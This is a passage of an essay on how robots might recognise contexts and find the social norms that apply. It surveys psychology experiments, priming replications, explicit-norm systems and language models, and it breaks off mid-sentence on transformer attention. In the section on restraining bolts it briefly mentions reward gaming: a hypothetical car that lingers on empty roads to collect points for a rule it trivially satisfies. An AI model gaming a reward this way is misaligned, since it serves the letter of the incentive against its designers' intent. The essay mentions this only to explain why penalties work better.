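The most dependable way to stop the regress is to limit where the robot works, as with the cafeteria robot that clears tables. Malle and colleagues expect such a robot to recognise its contexts faster and more accurately, because it searches for a few listed signs instead of scanning everything. Wheeler agrees that the frame problem is "no more than a nuisance" if designers can define in advance every context and everything that could matter in it.

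In the 1960s and early 1970s, AI researchers relied on such limits when they built programs for "micro-worlds", artificial situations whose few relevant features they had fixed beforehand. They expected to extend these methods to common sense, but Dreyfus reports that there were no successful follow-ups. A cafeteria robot doesn't need to be extended in this way, but a real cafeteria can be used for things other than serving meals. If it hosts a blood drive one afternoon, the robot might clear away the biscuits meant for the donors. The robot needs some way to detect that it has left its domain, and its designers can't list every sign of that.

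An agent can also avoid naming the context by letting features trigger norms directly. Wheeler describes such a mechanism in Barbara Webb's robotic model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so the cricket moves towards that side. Two nerve cells connect the ears to her movements, and their timing matches the rhythm of the song, so sounds with another rhythm don't produce the right movements. The cricket doesn't have to identify sounds in general or decide that she is in a mating context, because the mechanism only works in that context.

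A library robot could have a similar detector, tuned to the pattern of the building's fire alarm and connected to its evacuation norms. It would respond quickly whatever context the robot believed it was in, but it would also respond to a recording of the alarm in a training video. Wheeler thinks such mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour within a context, but finds it mysterious how any collection of them could cope with an open-ended range of new contexts. Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which continually consulted their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Because they responded only to fixed features, he judged that they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem.

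Norms and contexts can also constrain each other, so an agent doesn't have to identify either one first. Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to be in a library or a bookshop. Its first look round brings three norms to mind, about whispering, returning books to the trolley and sharing the desks. Each comes to mind 80% of the time in libraries and 20% in bookshops. If they come to mind independently, each multiplies the odds of a library by four, so the odds become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The robot can then look for a loans desk to confirm the guess.

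If the same row of bookshelves prompted all three norms, however, they count as one clue, and the probability is only 80%. A robot that overlooks this will count the same evidence three times and become too confident. The robot can check its guess against what people are doing, since actual whispering is new evidence, but there may be nobody to watch when the building opens. Mutual constraint works well when the first clues are roughly right and come from different sources, but it doesn't supply a missing feature, such as the unlisted alarm.

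Finally, the robot can ask a person about its context, just as it can ask about a goal that matches none of its prescriptions. This lets it rely on a human sense of relevance, which it lacks, and one answer from a librarian could settle whether story hour has begun. But asking takes time, interrupts people, and may break the norm of quiet. The person may also be mistaken or, like Briggs's operator, dishonest.

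A robot also won't ask unless it has some doubt. If its designers tell it to ask whenever it gives no context a probability of at least 90%, the robot that ignores the alarm won't ask, because it is 99% sure that nothing is wrong. People can help by speaking up without being asked, if the robot can act on what they say. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a shop manager telling a cleaning robot to clean another aisle because an unusual spill has made this one unsafe. The robot has no time to learn about the spill by trial and error. It has to connect the manager's reason to its cleaning norm and suspend the norm in that aisle only.

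## Experiments on how people call up norms

People constantly recognise contexts and find the norms for them, usually without noticing, but psychologists have only recently begun to study how. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that there was no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) then tested two assumptions behind context indexing: that a context brings its norms to mind quickly, and that most norms belong to one context or a few.

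### Listing the norms of a scene

Malle and colleagues' method grew out of older research on how people classify scenes. In 1983 Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway asked people to list activities appropriate in various scenes. The answers were systematic, and Tversky and Hemenway treated them as evidence of how people categorise scenes. Malle and colleagues think the lists also reveal norms, which seems right, since the question was about what is appropriate rather than what usually happens.

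In the first study, 119 people looked at photographs of everyday public places. Some saw a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest, and the rest saw a library, a beach, a boardroom and a cave. A sentence before each picture gave the viewer a role, such as farm worker. Each person answered one question about all four scenes: what they were supposed to do there, what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do. They had 60 seconds per scene to type as many answers as they could. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

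People typed about six norms per scene. Two thirds of the answers came in the first 30 seconds, and most people stopped before their time was up. A library surely has more than six norms, so the lists are a sample of what comes to mind first. People had more trouble thinking of prohibitions, listing 5.0 per scene compared with 6.4 prescriptions, and they agreed less about them. On average, 37% of participants named each of a scene's ten most common prescriptions, compared with 27% for the ten most common prohibitions. Norms that more people named tended to appear earlier in the lists, though the correlation was weak.

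To measure how specific the norms were to each scene, the researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each of the eight scenes, or 80 per type. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared for only one scene, and the other ten entries were five norms that each appeared for two scenes. This is a little below the 95% the group had reported from its initial research. Permissions were similar, at 82.5%, but only 48.8% of prohibitions were unique to one scene.

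The researchers ran a larger repeat of the study, with 120 people for each norm type and 30 seconds per scene, to check whether people had simply typed whatever the pictures reminded them of. They asked some participants what the picture brought to mind, and others what they would want to do there. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. What people wanted to do overlapped with what they thought they should do, but the two lists were clearly different. The researchers also replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", in case the word "not" had slowed people down. Participants still produced fewer prohibitions, agreed less about them, and tied them less closely to particular scenes.

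### Judging one action at a time

Malle and colleagues suspected that prohibitions come to mind differently from prescriptions. Someone who enters a place needs to know what to do there, so it helps if the place calls up prescriptions. Calling up all its prohibitions would mostly be wasted effort, because they would rule out things the person was never going to do. Some beaches need an explicit rule against nudity because other beaches allow it, but they don't need one against murder. Retrieving a prohibition only when the person considers the act would be more efficient.

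The second study tested this with yes-or-no questions, and 322 people gave usable answers. Each participant saw a picture of a scene with a question such as "Should you do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?", followed by 14 actions, one at a time. Seven of the actions were local, which meant people in the first study had often named them for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal, taken from the lists for other scenes. If the picture had already called up the scene's norms, people should accept the local actions faster.

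| Norm type | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time to accept local | Time to accept nonlocal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones, but they were slower on local prohibitions than on nonlocal ones. The researchers could not readily explain this reversal, and an unfinished replication with new scenes found people equally slow on both kinds of prohibition. The more reliable finding is that people were no faster on local prohibitions than on nonlocal ones.

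People were also worse at telling which prohibitions belonged to a scene than which prescriptions did. The researchers measured this with d′ (d-prime), which indicates how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of their general tendency to say yes. Zero means they can't tell them apart at all. The average d′ was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. On the usual assumptions, someone choosing between one local and one nonlocal action would pick the local one about 85% of the time with prescriptions and 64% with prohibitions (guessing would give 50%).

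Malle and colleagues conclude that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones. But d′ scores alone can't establish this. If littering is forbidden in both the library and the cave, someone who says so for both is right, yet the second answer lowers their score. Such overlap can't fully explain the result, though, because people also accepted fewer of the local prohibitions than of the local prescriptions.

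The response times have other possible explanations too. Participants may have responded faster to prescribed and permitted actions, such as reading, because people often do these things in a library and they fit the picture better than shouting does, whether or not a norm had come to mind. The check on associations counts against this explanation for the typed lists, but the researchers didn't run a similar check on response times. It may also take longer to judge that something is wrong. People were slow to answer "no" when asked whether an action was allowed, which amounts to judging it forbidden. The idea that people retrieve prohibitions by considering the action fits all these results, but it is still only a plausible hypothesis.

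### Two indexes and a leaky boundary

If the hypothesis is right, people have something like two indexes. One lists what they should do in each context, and the other lists where each action is forbidden. A robot that copied this would load its prescriptions on entering a library, such as answering calls and returning books to the shelves. It would look up "talking aloud" only when its planner proposed it, and would then find that it is forbidden in libraries.

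This arrangement suits a robot that plans mainly from prescriptions, and it would take little computation. Suppose a robot has 3,000 prohibitions, five for each of 600 kinds of action. If it is considering eight actions, it has to look up only 40 prohibitions.

However, the second index works only if the robot describes its action in the right way. Briggs's robot would have found nothing under "go straight". The robot still needs to know where it is, because its entry for talking aloud would list libraries and theatres but not playgrounds.

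The results for nonlocal prescriptions show another problem with indexing norms by context. People rarely listed the same prescription for two scenes, but when asked directly, they agreed that about half of the nonlocal ones applied. Someone looking at a boardroom may not think of "keep your voice down", but may well accept it as a norm there. An index built from people's lists would leave out many norms like this, so the 87.5% figure overstates how separate contexts are.

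The 51% figure is probably off in the other direction, because the researchers left out absurd nonlocal actions, such as checking out books in a public restroom. People would have rejected most of these. The true overlap between the scenes therefore lies between the two figures, but neither study shows exactly where.

Malle and colleagues suggest that some of the nonlocal norms may also apply only weakly, which a yes-or-no question can't detect. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four other studies in which people consistently distinguished grades of prohibition, from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" to "forbidden", and made similar distinctions among prescriptions. This supports storing a robot's norms on a scale of strength, as Malle and colleagues propose.

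### A picture of a library

An earlier set of experiments tested whether a place can affect behaviour even when participants are not asked about norms. In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis showed 50 students a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform for 30 seconds. Everyone who saw the platform, and some who saw the library, expected to visit the place afterwards. All the students then had to decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words.

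Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average. Those who had only looked at a picture of the library took 568 milliseconds, and those who had seen a picture of the platform took 578. The picture did not reliably affect how quickly students recognised unrelated words. So the library seemed to make people think of silence only if they expected to go there.

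In a second experiment, 69 students saw the same pictures and then read ten words aloud into a microphone. Those expecting to visit the library spoke about 1.4 decibels more softly than the others, a difference a listener would barely notice. How often they had visited a library in the past month did not affect how loudly they spoke. In the third experiment, 42 students saw either an exclusive restaurant or the railway platform and then ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. The restaurant group brushed crumbs off the table 1.8 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the others. A month earlier, the researchers had measured how quickly each student connected that restaurant with good manners, and the quicker students in the restaurant group cleaned up more.

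If these results are right, people don't call up the norms of every place they see. Someone walking past a library on the way to lunch has no reason to whisper, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis argue that the norm becomes active when the place matters to what the person is doing. A robot could use the same filter by loading norms for places on its route and ignoring a library on a poster. A follow-up, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003), found that the library norm came to mind only when people's tendency to conform was also active.

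There are good reasons to doubt the results on behaviour. The experiments were small, and the main test in each only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Research on social priming, the idea that incidental cues can change what people do, also has a poor record of replication. In a well-known 1998 study that Dijksterhuis co-wrote, people did better on a quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reported that nine experiments had failed to reproduce the effect.

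*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) gathered 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. Of the 18 replications whose teams included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. The original studies averaged 63 participants, about as many as the library experiments, while the replications averaged 434.

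Other researchers still defend priming. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and concluded that the effect is real, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that their own evidence doesn't support this conclusion, and challenges them to produce the effect in the laboratory. A new experiment seems the fairer test, because a statistical correction must estimate how biased the published studies are, whereas an experiment with a plan fixed in advance can avoid most of the bias.

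No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the library experiments. The findings about softer voices and tidier tables are weak evidence until one does. The word-recognition result is a little more credible, because it concerns only what comes to mind. Psychologists have long known that people recognise "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse", and Mac Giolla and colleagues did not include effects of this kind in their review. But the claim that the library norm depends on an intended visit still rests on three groups of about 17 students each.

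In the closest thing to a retest, *How do habits guide behavior?*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) used the same method with sports stadiums instead of a library. They told half of 102 students that they would visit a stadium later, then had everyone search for a boot hidden in photographs of stadiums or kitchens and say "boot" on finding it. Students who often went to stadiums said it more loudly when the photographs showed a stadium, whether or not they expected a visit. The effect therefore depended mainly on past visits rather than on the plan to go, the reverse of the library result.

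Both could be true. Talking loudly at a stadium is a habit rather than a norm, because nobody there demands it. People acquire habits through repetition, whereas a child can learn the norm of being quiet in libraries by hearing about it. But the stadium experiment is also a small priming study, so it deserves the same caution.

Aarts and Dijksterhuis also describe an older field experiment that didn't use pictures. Robert Cialdini and colleagues put handbills in students' mailboxes. The students dropped more of them on the floor when it was already covered in handbills than when it was spotless, and dropped the fewest when it was clean except for one chewed piece of watermelon. They presumably knew the norm against littering in every case, but a conspicuous violation seems to have reminded them of it. This suggests that people who know the right norm for a place may still need something in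 the scene to bring it to mind.

### What the photographs had already settled

The 2021 studies used only eight scenes, all public and chosen to be distinct from one another. The participants were online volunteers, and most of those in the first study were white. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that societies differed even on the same behaviour in the same situation. A robot would need different entries in different countries, and the proportion of norms that are specific to one context might vary too.

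A more important limit for the frame problem is that the researchers had identified much of the context for participants before anyone answered. They had picked familiar places that were easy to recognise from a photograph, and had told each participant what role to play. Nobody had to work out whether the library was holding story hour, or whether they were a customer or a waiter. The studies therefore measure what happens after people recognise a context, and only the easiest part of recognising it.

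Malle and colleagues describe defining a context, and saying what makes two contexts the same, as one of the thorniest problems in cognitive science. People keep track of a huge number of contexts and usually find the right norms, but how they do so "is currently unknown". The studies also leave open whether norms are linked to one another in memory or whether features of the scene activate them together. Ordinary associations would be a poor guide to norms. Tables and chairs are closely connected in people's minds, but the norms for them differ, since one should eat at the table and sit on the chair.

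Human success shows that a physical system can do the task quickly. Participants took about 1.1 seconds to read a phrase, accept it as a local prescription and press a key. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, which is too slow to go through thousands of norms one after another in that time. People must either search many norms at once or leave most of them out, but the experiments don't show which.

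## Programs and robots with explicit norms

Engineers can build a machine that stores norms and reasons over them without knowing how people find the right norms. Several such programs have passed tests, but it is often unclear how much of their success is due to the programs and how much to what people prepared for them. To find out, we can ask who listed the norms, who defined the contexts, and who chose the features that identify a context.

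### Norms with a margin of doubt

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) proposes storing each norm with an interval that records how well the evidence supports it. A robot new to a library, for example, may see a sign forbidding conversation, two readers whispering, and a group chatting at the checkout desk. It would lose most of this evidence if it had to classify talking as either forbidden or permitted.

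The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence, and has the form [α, β]. The lower number, α, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. The gap between them is the share that is undecided. In one of the paper's examples, the prohibition on talking in a library has the interval [0.3, 0.6], so 0.3 of the evidence supports it, 0.4 opposes it and 0.3 is undecided. The prohibition on yelling has the interval [0.9, 1]. Unlike a single probability of 0.5, the interval distinguishes an agent with no evidence, which starts at [0, 1], from one with plenty of evenly split evidence, which would be close to [0.5, 0.5].

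Each observation has an interval of its own, and the agent takes a weighted average:

new α = p₁ × (old α) + p₂ × (α from the observation)

new β = p₁ × (old β) + p₂ × (β from the observation)

The weights p₁ and p₂ sum to 1. The paper gives no values for them, so this example uses 0.9 for the old interval and 0.1 for the observation. The agent starts from [0.3, 0.6] and sees a librarian silence someone who is talking. If this fully supports the prohibition, the observation's interval is [1, 1]. The new α is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and the new β is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Then the agent sees the same librarian chatting with a borrower, which counts fully against the prohibition and has the interval [0, 0]. The agent's interval becomes about [0.33, 0.58].

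The two observations contradict each other, but each narrowed the interval, from a width of 0.30 to 0.27 and then to 0.24. A narrow interval therefore means the agent has made many observations, not that people agree. The formula also doesn't account for whether an observation belongs to the context in question.

Sarathy and colleagues tested what happens when an agent is unsure which context some of its observations belong to. Their data came from an experiment in which 360 people judged whether actions were permitted in pictured scenes. Two simulated agents learned from these judgements while moving from a library into a boardroom. One could always identify the room it was in, while the other was uncertain near the boardroom door and counted its observations there towards both rooms.

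| Permitted action | People who agreed | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the door |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

All four of the first agent's intervals contain the figure people gave. The second agent's intervals are narrower, because it used the observations at the door twice, and all four miss. These are single runs, but they show that poor context recognition does more than make an agent look up the wrong norms on a particular occasion. An agent that learns while confused about its context keeps the resulting errors, and may still be too tolerant of talking in libraries long after leaving the doorway.

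The researchers set how certain each agent was of its context at every step, and allowed only two contexts. Neither agent looked at shelves or tables to work out where it was. The program learned how far people accept each action in a room, but not how to recognise the room.

### Norms learned from sentences

The program in Olson's thesis lets people add norms by stating them. It stores each norm in a frame with slots for the behaviour, the context and the evaluation. Given "You should not eat in the library", it fills the behaviour slot with an agent eating, the context slot with that agent being in a library, and the evaluation slot with "impermissible". The concepts come from a knowledge base of nearly a million facts, built on the open part of Cyc.

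About fifty handwritten rules turn sentences into frames. Some identify the evaluation, so that "must not" becomes impermissible and "may" becomes optional. Others identify the action, and nine identify a place or a time. If none of those nine matches, the program treats the norm as applying everywhere. It would therefore probably store "You should speak gently when someone is grieving" as a norm for every occasion, since grief is neither a place nor a time. Olson says later rules could cover other kinds of context.

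Olson tested the rules on 50 sentences that state norms, taken from sources such as etiquette books, and 55 that don't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The program recognised 48 of the 50 and wrongly found a norm in two of the 55, one of them "Jack was reading on the airplane". All 48 frames had the right meaning. But the sentences were short and simple, and Olson calls them a training dataset, so the scores don't show how well the rules would handle strangers' speech.

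The program can also recognise that a norm covers an act the norm doesn't mention. Suppose Karli has told it not to share her medical records, and it is about to tell a visitor that Karli has dementia. It sets up a hypothetical situation in which it has told the visitor, then queries whether it has shared a medical record in that situation. The knowledge base classes a dementia record as a kind of medical record, so the prohibition applies. Briggs's robot needed something like this to connect driving forward with knocking over a tower.

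The method works only if the knowledge base contains the connecting facts. In another of Olson's examples, Karli says, "Do not upset my husband." To follow this, the program would need to know what upsets him, and almost any piece of news could.

Olson tested the reasoning in SocialBot, an assistant on Microsoft Teams that tells members of a computer science department about each other's tastes. It keeps a preference private unless the owner has allowed it to share. In one test dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should refuse, because the general permission about juice doesn't cancel the ban on telling Socrates. SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered the possible types of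 conflict. But every dialogue concerned the same act, revealing a preference, and Olson and a colleague had written 57 extra rules for sentences about that act.

In a third evaluation, Olson tested whether teaching the program bad norms would corrupt it. Olson took 109 cases from psychological studies of moral development, 34 moral (such as hitting people) and 75 conventional (such as how to eat soup), and taught the program the reverse of each norm. The program initially accepted all 34 reversed moral norms. When Olson added seven basic moral norms, including prohibitions on harm and lying and a duty to help, it resisted 28 of the 34 while still adopting 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. It resisted all 27 reversed prohibitions but only one of the seven reversed duties.

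To connect the seven hand-written norms to the cases, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules, which together outnumbered the cases. One of the rules classes banishing someone for a disability as discrimination. Even with these additions, the program found a path through its knowledge base from talking back to a teacher to harm, and treated the convention against talking back as a moral matter.

### Norms learned by watching shoppers

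A program can also learn norms from what people do. In 2025, Scheutz and Little did this in a simulated supermarket in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with points for success and penalties for mistakes, so an agent that learns norms this way has to break them first. In the supermarket, an ordinary reinforcement learner sometimes committed more than 50 violations in a single early training round.

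Scheutz and Little's agent watches other shoppers before it acts. If every shopper it has seen in a given situation did the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory. If they did different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden.

In the first test, the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had only one allowed action on 278 of the 349 squares where it might have to choose a move, or 80%. With so few choices left, it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its own training. The ordinary learner needed about 1,500 rounds to do as well.

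This greatly reduces the number of options to consider. But most of the "obligations" are not norms in Malle and colleagues' sense, because nobody demands the actions they prescribe, such as turning left at the yoghurt. Scheutz and Little accept that an observed action may just be the best one available, so they add a second method. It compares whole shopping trips, finds places that all of them passed through, and records what changed from one place to the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, the program inferred that a shopper must take a basket, put food in it, pay, and go to the exit. Paying is a real norm, while taking a basket is mostly a convenience, but an agent can't tell them apart by watching well-behaved shoppers because it never sees either rule broken.

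The shoppers it watched were also programs, and the norms they demonstrated came from the designers. The designers had written twelve monitors to detect violations such as shoplifting, stealing a cart, or standing too close to another player. In the basket test, they trained the demonstrator with a penalty of 50 points per violation.

The designers also chose what counts as a situation. For the walk to the baskets, a situation was only the agent's position on the grid. An agent with only this information would take the obligatory step forward even if a child was standing there. It would also have trouble in a shop with a different layout. If an accident left it on a square where it had never seen a shopper, every action would be forbidden, including moving off the square.

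### Norms as penalties

In another approach, the designer states the norms and the agent learns to follow them. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a version called ordered normative restraining bolts, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. For each norm, the designer writes a formula describing what violates it, such as leaving home and not reaching the market by sunset. A small program checks for the violation, and the agent loses points each time it occurs.

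Penalizing violations works better here than rewarding obedience. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why with the rule that a car must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians. A car that earned points for satisfying it could therefore learn to linger on empty roads to earn more points.

The designer also ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that will make the agent respect the ranking. The test environment is a small map where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The top-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid areas with bandits. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With both, it crossed the first dangerous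 area, which it couldn't avoid, and went around the second, although the path through it offered more to collect.

The merchant also handled norms that apply only after it has broken another norm. When bandits attacked it in a forbidden area, it gave up its goods as required. In another test, it was not allowed to gather wood until a permission took effect after 15 steps. It left the first tree alone and took wood from a later one. Designers can suspend a norm this way without retraining the agent, although they may have to recalculate some penalties.

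Calculating the penalties for the two norms about sunset and bandits took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, therefore search for good penalties by trying many combinations, and use neural networks so the agent can handle a more complicated world. They also loosen the ranking, because a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would never drive anywhere, since any journey carries some risk.

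They tested the new version in the video game Pac-Man, with invented norms about eating ghosts. An agent without norms ate about 3.6 ghosts per game. A "vegan" agent, which must not eat any, ate one in roughly 200 games, though its average score fell from 1,498 to 839. Another agent had the same prohibition, plus a more important duty to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. It ate just over one ghost per game, close to the minimum this duty requires, and missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games.

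Training builds the norms into these agents' choices, so they don't have to search a list of norms while they play. They avoid most of the computational frame problem when they act because the computation was done during training. But the training depends on labels, such as "at market" or "ate the blue ghost", which the penalty system uses to identify what is happening. The designers supply a function that attaches these labels to each state of the game, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that having such a function would be a strong assumption in many real settings. A camera might mislabel a scene, and the agent would then be penalized for permitted acts or escape penalties for violations.

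Some of this difficulty appeared when the Pac-Man agents learned from images of the screen. One norm allowed them to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. Both ghosts turn pale when they become edible, and agents that learned from images broke this norm about twice as often as agents given a prepared description of the game, even though the labels were still correct. When the duty to eat a ghost conflicted with a prohibition, agents trained from images did not learn to play well.

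### What the designers supplied

| System | Who lists the norms | Who defines the contexts | Who chooses the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues | People judging pictured scenes, for actions the researchers selected | Researchers: a library and a boardroom | Nobody, since researchers set the agent's certainty about its context |
| Olson | Users, in simple sentences, plus seven moral norms from Olson | Users, within the places and times the rules can extract | Authors of the knowledge base and the rules |
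| Scheutz and Little | Designers, through the demonstrators they trained | Designers: the task and the agent's situation in the shop | Designers: grid position and a list of facts about the shopper |
| Neufeld and colleagues | Designers | Designers, in the conditions of each norm | Designers, through the labels |

The last column varies least. Ordinary people can supply norms, and in Olson's program they can supply some contexts, but none of these systems finds a new kind of feature on its own and works out that it matters to a norm. If the merchant passed an injured traveller, there would be no label for it. A designer could add a norm about helping the injured, but it would have no effect until somebody also added the label.

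The systems solve part of the problem within their vocabularies. Olson's program goes furthest, because it can connect an act to a norm through several facts that nobody entered with that norm in mind. Scheutz and Little's agent learns which options it can ignore, and the merchant learns which route respects two norms at once. These problems are not trivial, even in a small world, but they involve reasoning about features that someone has already judged relevant. Dreyfus's objection was about that earlier judgement.

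### The case for a fixed vocabulary

The advantage of letting people make the judgement is that they can read the result and correct it. If a robot had learned that talking in the library is probably fine, a librarian could look up the interval [0.57, 0.78] and change it. A SocialBot user can change a privacy norm with one sentence. Correcting a behaviour spread across millions of trained weights is harder, and it may be difficult to tell whether the correction has changed anything else.

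An agent with stored norms can also cite them to explain its behaviour. In Scheutz and Little's example, the agent says, "I had to pay before leaving the store". Like Malle and colleagues, they argue that an agent trained only on rewards can't do this. The difference matters most when the agent has to break one norm to keep another. The merchant's owner would want to know whether the merchant entered bandit country to meet the deadline or because it hadn't noticed the bandits, and a program that tracks each norm separately can record which norm it broke.

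A robot can explain its reasoning accurately and still be wrong about the situation because it left out something that mattered. For example, a robot that hushes the children at story hour could truthfully explain that it is in a library and that people should be quiet there. This explanation would help the librarian find the fault, since it shows that the robot doesn't know about story hour. Explicit norms are therefore more useful for correcting a mistake than for preventing it the first time.

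This trade-off is worthwhile where mistakes do little harm and surprises are rare. Many robots will each work in one building, at one job, among people who can correct them. Their designers can ask those people which norms suit the robot's role, much as psychologists ask people to list the norms of a scene. The answers may differ from the norms for a human in the same job. For example, diners might welcome a question about the meal from a human waiter but not from a robot. Prohibitions come to mind less readily than prescriptions, so designers should also ask whether each of the robot's possible actions is forbidden.

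The trade-off is worse for a robot that follows its owner around town, because every few days it would encounter something new that its vocabulary has no term for.

### Language models as a source of labels

Language models might fill some of these gaps, because they can describe a scene in words that no designer listed. Some robotics programs already divide the work between a language model and a formal system. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes AutoTAMP, in which a language model translates a person's request into a formal specification and a symbolic planner checks whether the robot can physically carry it out. The division is different in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026), where a formal store of concepts determines whether an event was typical or atypical and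 the language model puts the robot's explanation into natural words.

A norm system could borrow from both arrangements, though neither was built to find norms. A language model would produce a description of the scene in the library, such as "children seated on cushions, adult reading aloud, probably story hour". An explicit reasoner would then look up the norms for story hour, check the robot's plan against them, and keep a record that a librarian could read. Scheutz and Little similarly suggest that an agent stranded in an unfamiliar state might consult a model trained on such tasks to find out whether it is breaking a norm and how to get out of that state.

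The reasoner could catch some of the language model's mistakes, such as a label that contradicts the building's timetable, but not its omissions. If the model described the cushions and the picture book but left out the smoke coming under the door, the reasoner would correctly conclude from that description that the robot should carry on shelving and let the children make noise.

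## Whether learned models escape the problem

When a robot relies on a language model to describe a scene, the model selects which facts to include without having been given a rule for selecting them. If learned models are good at this, much of the relevance problem may come from writing knowledge down as separate statements. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1990s, when neural networks were tiny.

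### No list to search

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers.

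A model trained this way will probably continue "She took the call in the reading room and" with something like "whispered". It doesn't look up a norm of quiet under "library". The same weights also hold whatever it learned about funerals and swimming pools, but that has little effect on this prediction.

This solves much of the computational frame problem. A given model does about the same amount of arithmetic per token whether its training covered ten norms or ten thousand. A model that reasons at length before answering does more computation, but the extra amount depends on the question and not on how many norms it has learned. Most of the computation happens during training, as it does for Neufeld and colleagues' agents.

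The case for escaping the relevance problem is more philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as one for classical AI, which has to capture open-ended relevance with "propositional, language-like representations". A network has no such store of sentences, so the problem as worded doesn't apply to it. Horgan and Tienson think the key to a non-classical solution might be to treat a brain or a network as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time under mathematical laws. Such a system can settle into a state without first examining the alternatives, as a marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom.

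There is also reason to expect that language models can learn relevance from text. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which these models can pick up. Relevance may leave similar patterns. For example, people who describe giving directions to someone hard of hearing mention the hearing aid but seldom the carpet.

Marcello Guarini tried a small version of the idea long before language models, in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn morality without principles. Guarini trained a simple network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, such as one person killing another in self-defence, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network could then classify cases it hadn't seen, without having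 been given any moral principles. Guarini concluded that some non-trivial classification is possible without consulting explicit principles.

Guarini thought that principles best explain how people revise their moral verdicts. If a friend points out that you excused one killing and condemned another much like it, you look for a difference between them that matters, and if you can't find one, you change one of the verdicts. Guarini's network could not compare its own verdicts this way, so someone had to notice any inconsistency and retrain it. A current language model can discuss the two cases and propose a principle to separate them, so this limit applies to it much less. But the principle it states may not be the one that produced its verdicts.

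Guarini's network also received each case in a few words, with the motive or the consequence already picked out. It learned how those features count, which is the role defaults play in Horty's account, but it had no irrelevant details such as carpet or ceiling lights to disregard. A language model gets much longer and messier input, so it needs some way to give a few words more weight than the rest.

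### What attention computes

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their central operation, attention, updates the numbers representing each token by mixing in information from other tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

For every token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The formula is:

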